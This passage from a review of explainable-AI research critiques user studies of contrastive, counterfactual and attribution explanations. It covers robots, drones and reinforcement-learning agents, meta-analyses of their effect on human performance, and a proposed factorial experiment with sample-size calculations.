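| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixes them by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flips a pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
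| Drone heads for a charging station | It was not at the charging station | Full |
| Drone hands over supplies | It has reached the responder with supplies not yet delivered | Neither |
| Drone heads for the depot | It has no supplies and is not at the depot | Neither |

("Neither" means that the preference was not significant.)

The two cases where people preferred the full explanation show how a foil can lead an explanation to omit useful facts. For the pancake, the program's foil was flipping it by tossing it in the air, so the explanation left out that the first side was cooked. Winikoff thinks participants may not have had tossing in mind. The drone's explanation contrasted heading for the station with charging the battery, so it left out that the battery was low, which anyone wondering why the drone had stopped helping would have needed to know.

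Participants who saw only one kind of explanation did not rate contrastive explanations as significantly better in quality or as closer to the right level of detail in any scenario. But they trusted both the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042) more with contrastive explanations than with full ones.

| Median trust, out of 5 | Contrastive | No explanation | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
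| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

(The paper gives the medians for full explanations as 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone in one passage, and the other way round in another. The groups come in the same order either way.)

Neither kind of explanation raised trust significantly compared with no explanation. Full explanations seem to have done some harm. In the spatula and charging-station scenarios, people who read them were significantly less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. So contrastive explanations may have done better than full ones mainly because they avoided this harm. With about 35 people per group, though, a simple comparison would miss a true difference of d = 0.5 nearly half the time, so a modest benefit over no explanation remains possible.

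Winikoff suspects that explanations can lower trust if they are too long or complex. Citing a later study by Kaptein and others, he also raises the possibility that people are less inclined to follow a system that tells them what they already know. For example, the full explanation for fetching the ingredients included the facts that the robot had not collected them and wanted to make pancakes. Kaptein likewise concludes in *Explaining Robot Behaviour* that children may follow a robot's suggestions more often without an explanation.

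The drone's full explanations also contained an apparent mistake in two of the three scenarios. The drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but one reason in the published explanation is that it had a task to guide the responder. The contrastive versions leave this mistake out, which could have made the drone seem more reliable. The robot's explanations contain no such mistake, and the difference in trust was clearer there.

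Contrast may also explain little of Winikoff's results on trust. Four of the six contrastive explanations did not mention a foil, so in those cases participants read only a shorter list of reasons. As in Lai and colleagues' experiments on film reviews, no group saw an equally short explanation that the program had selected in some other way.

Both machines acted sensibly in every scenario, so higher trust was appropriate. But the experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations help people trust a machine only when they should, because an explanation that made people trust a faulty drone just as much would have scored equally well.

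People's preferences poorly predicted what raised their trust. Winikoff reports that a 2024 study by Amitai and others found a similar mismatch between preference and effectiveness with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error.

### Predicting a learned agent

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state the agent can be in, rather than a goal tree. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested whether people can predict an agent's behavior more easily if an explanation describes only how the agent's policy differs from one they already know.

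Participants first memorised the policy of a maze player called Alice: move up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stay put if the way is blocked. They then saw a decision tree for a new agent. A complete tree gave the agent's action in every state. A contrastive tree used this rule, where π_A is Alice's policy:

explanation(s) = π(s) if π(s) ≠ π_A(s), and otherwise "same as Alice"

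Participants could still see the tree while they predicted the agent's move from a marked square. Each made eight predictions, covering both kinds of tree in four combinations of size. Small trees had four or five end points, and large ones had nine or ten. The researchers analysed data from 51 of the 87 participants and excluded the 36 who had failed the practice questions.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Significantly faster | Significantly easier, by rating |
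| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | Neither | Complete |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | Neither | Neither |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete | Neither |

The contrastive tree was never significantly better than the complete one. Its best result came when it was about half the size, but even then people were no faster and not significantly more accurate. Narayanan and colleagues think remembering Alice's policy took extra effort. Whenever a contrastive tree led to "same as Alice", participants had to apply a second rule to get the answer.

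This drawback may be acceptable for much larger policies. The researchers kept even the large trees small enough to fit on a screen, and they generated the policies at random, whereas an agent that replaces a familiar one might behave as the old one did in nearly every state. The trees also described what the agent did without giving its reasons, so the experiment provides little evidence about contrastive answers to "why?". It does show that leaving out shared information doesn't always make an explanation easier to use.

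Contrast seems more useful when the task is to compare agents. Narayanan and colleagues describe an earlier study by Amitai and Amir in which people were better at choosing the stronger of two trained agents after seeing a summary of where the agents disagreed than after seeing a complete summary of each.

### Reasons for a robot's route

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, applied selection and contrast to a robot crossing a grid of streets. Their program first finds the critical squares, where the choice of direction matters. For each possible move a from square s, it calculates an average over the squares s′ where the robot might end up:

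ω(s, a) = Σ δ(s, a, s′) · ρ(s′)

Here δ is the probability of ending up at s′, and ρ(s′) is the expected distance from there to the destination. A square is critical if the gap between the highest and lowest values of ω exceeds a chosen threshold. In the paper's example, the robot is at square 10 and has a 90 per cent chance of moving as intended; otherwise it stays where it is. Moving east leaves an expected distance of 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 5.7 squares, and moving south leaves about 9.7. The gap is 4, so with a threshold of zero the square is critical.

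The program can add two kinds of reason. One compares the moves by their effect on the outcome ("because it leads to the shortest route"). The other compares them by how many critical decisions each leaves open ("because it leads to the most flexible future route"). Both imply a comparison with every other move without naming a foil, and the first also reveals the robot's objective.

The 100 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, saw three maps with seven versions of the explanation for each. The versions ranged from no explanation to one that gave both kinds of reason at the critical squares. Participants rated how well they understood each version and how much they trusted it to be correct.

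Adding a reason for a single move raised understanding, and the reason about the shortest route also clearly raised trust. But people felt they understood a route less well when the explanation covered only the critical squares, and 58 per cent preferred the list of every move, compared with 26 per cent for the selective version. The combined version did not raise understanding as predicted, although people spent less time on it than on the full list. The abstract's claim that contrastive explanations increase understanding and trust fits the results for the separate reasons better than those for the complete design.

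These results are also less certain than they look. The main statistical tests treat 2,100 ratings as independent, although each person supplied 21 of them. Participants also only rated their own understanding and never had to predict a move or spot a bad one, so it is unclear whether the list of every move was more informative or just looked more thorough.

Winikoff reports that in a study of driverless cars by Omeiza and others (2021), people who received contrastive explanations did not understand the car significantly better than people who received ordinary answers to "why?", but they were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. Contrastive explanations may help with that decision because blame often depends on what the driver could have done instead. Winikoff's introduction cites the study as evidence that contrastive explanations are the most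 effective kind, but the mixed result he describes later supports a weaker claim.

### Adding a contrast to feature attributions

The experiments by Harbers, Broekens, Kaptein, Winikoff, Narayanan, Chen and their colleagues compared explanations that cite goals with ones that cite beliefs, short explanations with long ones, or an explanation with no explanation. No experiment included feature attribution, partly because a BDI agent's reasons are already in its tree, so the obvious alternative to a short explanation is a longer one from the same tree. These studies therefore can't show whether goal-based explanations are better than the feature attributions they might replace.

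*The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting* (Wu, 2024), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, did include attribution. In the study, 40 students supervised a simulated robot called Brutus as it searched burning offices for 11 injured people. Brutus faced choices such as whether to rescue someone or put out the fire in the room first. The program calculated a "moral sensitivity" score for each choice. If the score was below a threshold, Brutus decided alone, though the student could step in. Above the threshold, the student had to decide.

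Half of the students saw a bar chart of how much each feature of the situation contributed to the score. The other half saw the same chart plus a set of changed values that would have moved the score across the threshold. Wu calls the addition a contrastive explanation, but it is a counterfactual. It explained only why Brutus rather than the student was making the decision, or the reverse. It didn't explain why Brutus would rescue someone first instead of fighting the fire, and it had nothing to do with Brutus's goals.

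| | Attribution alone | Attribution and counterfactual | Reported p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.82 | 0.029 |
| Trust in its morality (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 5.39 | 0.55 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.59 | 0.97 |
| Decisions the student overruled | 6% | 1.6% | 0.092 |

The only significant result, higher trust in the robot's ability, is fragile. The published statistics suggest that Wu used a one-sided paired test, although the participants in the two groups were not paired. An ordinary two-sided comparison of the groups' averages gives p ≈ 0.06 for trust in the robot's ability. It also gives p ≈ 0.06 for satisfaction, which was lower with the counterfactual. Wu's p-value for satisfaction was 0.97 because the one-sided test could detect only an increase. The evidence that the counterfactual made people less satisfied is therefore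 about as strong as the evidence that it made them trust the robot's ability more.

Students who saw the counterfactual may also have overruled Brutus less often, which Wu takes as a possible sign of better understanding. It could equally be overreliance, because the thesis doesn't report whether the decisions they accepted were good. With 20 people in each group, a simple comparison would miss a true difference of d = 0.5 about two-thirds of the time. Wu recruited the students through personal contacts, and none were firefighters.

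The design could show whether a counterfactual adds to what attribution provides, but not whether a counterfactual could replace attribution, because no participant saw the counterfactual alone. A direct test of goal-based explanations would show one group the bar chart and another group Brutus's goal and the belief behind each choice. It would also include some bad decisions by Brutus and count how many each group overruled.

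## Reviews, meta-analyses and the problem of comparing studies

Only a minority of the experiments so far compared a new design directly with feature attribution. Reviewers have tried to learn more from the evidence by counting the tests and averaging their results.

### How many methods researchers have tested on people

*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, 100 of which introduced a method for generating them. Other researchers cite figures from it ranging from 7 to 31 per cent, because it counted several different things.

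| What researchers did | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran any user study | 36 of 117 papers | 31% |
| Tested a specific method on users | 25 of 117 papers | 21% |
| Tested their own new method on users | 25 of 100 method papers | 25% |
| Compared methods on users | 7 of 100 method papers | 7% |

Keane and colleagues state in their abstract that researchers had tested 21 per cent of methods on users, but that figure is correct only as a share of all 117 papers. It is sometimes reported as "fewer than 20 per cent", which is slightly too low. Keane and colleagues also found that the share of papers with user studies was falling as the field grew.

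*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) states in its abstract that only about 7 per cent of methods have been tested on users. The figure comes from Keane and colleagues, who gave it as the share of methods tested against another method. Delaney and colleagues describe it correctly later in the paper, but misprint the number of papers surveyed as 127.

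*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 97 papers from the previous five years in which people evaluated explanations, not only counterfactual ones. Because it leaves out papers without human evaluations, the total doesn't show what share of explanation methods researchers have tested with people.

More recently, Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found 235 reports that measured people's performance with attribution, counterfactual or example-based explanations. He excluded 82 of them because they had no control group that worked alone or with only the AI's prediction. User testing is no longer rare, but about a third of these reports can't show whether explanations improved performance.

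Some tests are also too small to be informative. Delaney and colleagues describe a study by Akula and others that compared a counterfactual method called CoCoX with several others, including LIME and Grad-CAM. CoCoX did best, but the researchers seem to have split 20 machine learning experts into ten groups, so the result for experts came from two people who each judged five pictures. The non-expert groups had about six people each.

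A much larger study by Cai and others, with 1,150 people, found no advantage for contrast. Participants drew everyday objects, such as avocados, and a program tried to identify them. When the program was wrong, seeing other drawings of the same object improved people's ratings of how well they understood the program, but seeing similar drawings of different objects did not. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the contrasting drawings may not have helped because people could see drawings from up to three other categories at once.

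### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis averages the results of separate experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined nine articles, and Haag's meta-analysis combined 27. Both covered only classification tasks and converted the results to standardised mean differences, which have the same scale as Cohen's d.

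| AI with explanation, compared with | Schemmer and colleagues (95% interval) | Haag (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| The AI's prediction alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

People clearly do better with an AI and an explanation than alone, but most of the gain seems to come from the AI's prediction. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 15 percentage points, a standardized effect of 0.09 is less than 1.5 points.

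Even that may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear randomisation or from excluding many participants. The average effect of adding an explanation was 0.28 in high-risk studies but only 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) in low-risk ones. When he left out the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06).

Effects also vary widely around these averages. Schemmer and colleagues' prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from −0.59 to 0.74. The largest benefit over the AI's prediction alone came from van der Waa and colleagues' insulin study, whose decision experiment had 15 people per group and found no significant difference in accuracy. An experiment this small can easily produce a large estimate by chance. Haag cites the study as an example of explanations improving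 performance, while Delaney and colleagues cite it as an example of counterfactuals failing to help.

The two meta-analyses differ on what counts as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues count the AI's stated confidence as one, whereas some of Haag's comparison groups saw the AI's confidence along with its prediction. This difference could matter a good deal, because in Cau and Spano's loan study, stated confidence influenced people more clearly than any of the explanations did.

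Schemmer and colleagues did not separate types of explanation. Haag did, again comparing each type with the AI's prediction alone.

| Type | Effect (95% interval) | What Haag includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) | Feature scores, heat maps and "why not?" explanations |
| Example-based | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) | Similar cases |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) | Changes that would alter the output, and changes that would not |

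Only attribution had a significant effect, but the explanation types did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.49). A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that the true difference between attribution and counterfactuals could be anywhere from about 0.4 in favour of attribution to 0.1 in favour of counterfactuals.

Haag's categories also don't match the distinction between contrast and attribution. He classes "why not?" explanations, which contrast the output with the one the person expected, as attribution, and anchors, which give conditions under which the output would stay the same, as counterfactuals. Selective and goal-based explanations have no category of their own. He also excluded experiments in which people predicted the model's output or saw explanations only after the task. As a result, neither meta-analysis has a pooled estimate that shows whether designs based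 on human explanation are better than attribution.

### Different control groups

Suppose one experiment finds that contrastive explanations beat no explanation by 0.3, and another finds that attribution beats no explanation by 0.1. We can conclude that contrastive explanations beat attribution by 0.2 only if the experiments used similar tasks, participants and AI systems. Upadhyay and colleagues' internship experiments could be compared in this way because they used the same timetables and reason codes. Most experiments don't even use the same kind of control group. For example, van der Waa and colleagues compared contrastive rules with no explanation, while Buçinca and colleagues compared contrastive explanations mainly with unilateral ones.

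Other researchers compare contrastive methods only with each other. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) introduced CAT, a method that explains a model's classification of a text by editing the text until the class changes. One model classified the headline "Search providers seek video find challenges" as science and technology. CAT changed the headline to "Healthcare providers seek to find challenges", which the model classified as business.

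CAT first uses an attribution method to find the most important words, then has a language model suggest replacements or additions. Separate classifiers score each new version for topics such as medicine. A topic counts as added if:

ζᵢ(x′) − ζᵢ(x) > τ

Here ζᵢ is the score for topic i, x is the original text, x′ is the edited one and τ is a fixed threshold. CAT favours versions that change the class, read fluently, need few edits and clearly change only a few topics. It shows users the edited text and the topics added and removed. For the headline, it added medicine and removed Windows and cryptography.

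In two studies with 75 people in total, participants found it easier to predict the model's classification with CAT than with a version of CAT that had no list of topics, or with two other contrastive methods, GYC and MICE. Every group saw a contrasting text, so the studies can't show whether contrast helps. The list of topics seems to have helped, perhaps partly because the topics CAT removes hint at the original class.

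*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) compared UFCE and DiCE, two programs that let users customise counterfactuals, and included a group without explanations. Participants played a version of the alien-feeding game in which each player looked after one alien and had limited time to collect leaves.

Suffian and colleagues report that UFCE improved players' performance, understanding, satisfaction and trust, and that players relied on its suggestions significantly more than on DiCE's. But only 70 of the 101 participants completed the experiment successfully, and 24 of those were in the control group, leaving 46 across the two programs. No participants saw attribution scores for the plants, so UFCE might not be better than attribution.

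### Different amounts of information

Explanations that differ in form usually differ in content too. Keane and colleagues cite studies by Förster and others in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much better than those with one. When people in an experiment prefer a list of ten feature scores to a counterfactual with one change, they may just want more information.

Interactive explanations have the same problem, because people who can adjust an explanation often learn more about the model than people who see a fixed one. In a laboratory experiment published in 2026, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tried to separate the effect of control from the effect of extra information. They gave 64 non-experts counterfactuals for a model with two possible outputs. Everyone could generate new sets of counterfactuals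 as often as they liked, and only the settings differed:

- For one group, the settings stayed fixed.
- For another, the program varied them at random.
- The third group chose how much weight each feature had and which features to exclude.

The groups did not differ in measured understanding or satisfaction. People who controlled the settings found the task the most demanding and frustrating, and people with fixed settings felt they understood the most. Some of the benefits that earlier studies attributed to interactivity may therefore have come from extra information.

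This is weak evidence, however, because each group had only about 21 people. The groups also didn't use the information equally, although they all had access to it. The group with random settings explored the counterfactuals in the most depth and spent the longest on each case.

### Explanations written by hand

Researchers wrote the explanations themselves in some studies, such as Ahn and colleagues' study of decisions about people, while in others, such as Forrest and colleagues' loan study, a program generated them from a model. Writing explanations by hand lets researchers control the wording, but it leaves out the mistakes that programs make. Delaney and colleagues cite work by Laugel and others in which about 30 per cent of counterfactuals in some domains were unlike any real case. They also report that a program called Revise failed to produce an explanation for 22 per cent of images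 of handwritten digits.

Even when a program succeeds, its counterfactuals may not resemble the ones people would give. Delaney and colleagues showed 42 people digits that a neural network had misclassified, such as a 5 labelled as a 3. Participants added or erased pixels to help the network label each image correctly. Four programs then produced counterfactuals for the same images. One, Min-Edit, looks for the closest counterfactual, much as in the alien-feeding game. Its changes can be too slight for a person to notice. People made larger changes, which brought the image closer to a typical example of the correct digit.

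Results from handwritten counterfactuals may therefore not apply to programs that look for the smallest change. Delaney and colleagues go further and conclude that people prefer explanations based on typical examples, but their participants only made images and did not choose between explanations or use them. An image of a more typical 5 could even be less helpful for understanding the network's mistake, because it might not show which small detail had misled the network.

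### Participants and tasks

Many participants in these experiments were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Suffian and colleagues chose the alien game so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, which avoids the problem of prior beliefs that arose in the experiments on alcohol and driving. They argue that players are in a similar position to patients or investors using an unfamiliar system.

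But doctors and loan officers know a great deal about their work, so explanations may affect them differently. In Wang and Yin's study of reoffending, attribution did best among people with some knowledge of the subject. Haag could not test whether familiarity with AI changes the effect of explanations, because too few studies reported suitable measures.

Haag suggests that results vary because people do better when the form of the information suits the task. A counterfactual explanation might help someone explore how a system works but slow down someone who has to classify cases quickly. If so, an average over many tasks would not reliably predict the result for any one of them.

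### An experiment that would isolate contrast

A factorial experiment, which varies two or more things independently, could separate the effect of contrast from these other differences. All participants would see the same cases and the same model's recommendations, and a program would generate the explanations from that model. Each explanation would give the scores of two options on two features. The experiment would vary the choice of features and their arrangement, as in these four versions for the renter's flats.

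| | Option by option | Contrastive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Largest contributions to flat A** | Flat A scores +4 for rent and +3 for commute. Flat B scores +4 for rent and +1 for commute. | On rent, flat A ties flat B, +4 to +4. On commute, flat A beats flat B, +3 to +1. |
| **Largest differences between the flats** | Flat A scores +3 for commute and −1 for noise. Flat B scores +1 for commute and 0 for noise. | On commute, flat A beats flat B, +3 to +1. On noise, flat B beats flat A, 0 to −1. |

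Each version has 20 words and four numbers. The two versions in each row contain the same information, so any difference between the columns would come from the contrastive wording. Comparing the rows would show whether selecting the features that distinguish the options helps even when the explanation is no shorter.

Two more groups would complete the design. One would see only the recommendation, to show whether any explanation helps. The other would see a standard attribution chart with every feature.

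The task would need a correct answer and more than two options, such as choosing which of four houses sold for the most. The foil would be the model's second choice in every group. The AI might be wrong in six cases out of 20, and the foil would be the correct answer in three of those six. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the foil was wrong whenever the AI was. Researchers would score the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong.

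Detecting a small effect would take many people. For an 80 per cent chance of finding a true difference of d = 0.2 between two groups at the usual significance threshold, the number needed in each group is:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

A study with six groups would then need 2,352 people, or 392 per group, to detect a rise from 70 to 72.4 per cent if the standard deviation of scores is 12 percentage points. With 48 people per group, as in Cau and Spano's study, researchers would detect a difference of this size only about one time in six. They would need about 1,940 people per group to detect an effect of 0.09, the average benefit of explanations in Haag's analysis.

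The factorial design lets researchers answer some questions with fewer participants. Testing the contrastive wording means comparing two groups with two others, so 196 people per group would be enough. Testing whether the wording helps more with one way of selecting features than with the other takes 784 per group, if the benefits differ by 0.2. Researchers would need about 430 per group to show that two designs are about equally good, with any difference smaller than 0.2 in either direction.

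The experiment would also need repeating on other tasks, because effects may depend on the task. Running all six groups of 392 on three tasks would take about 7,000 people, nearly as many as the 7,706 in all the experiments Haag combined to compare explanations with the AI's prediction alone.
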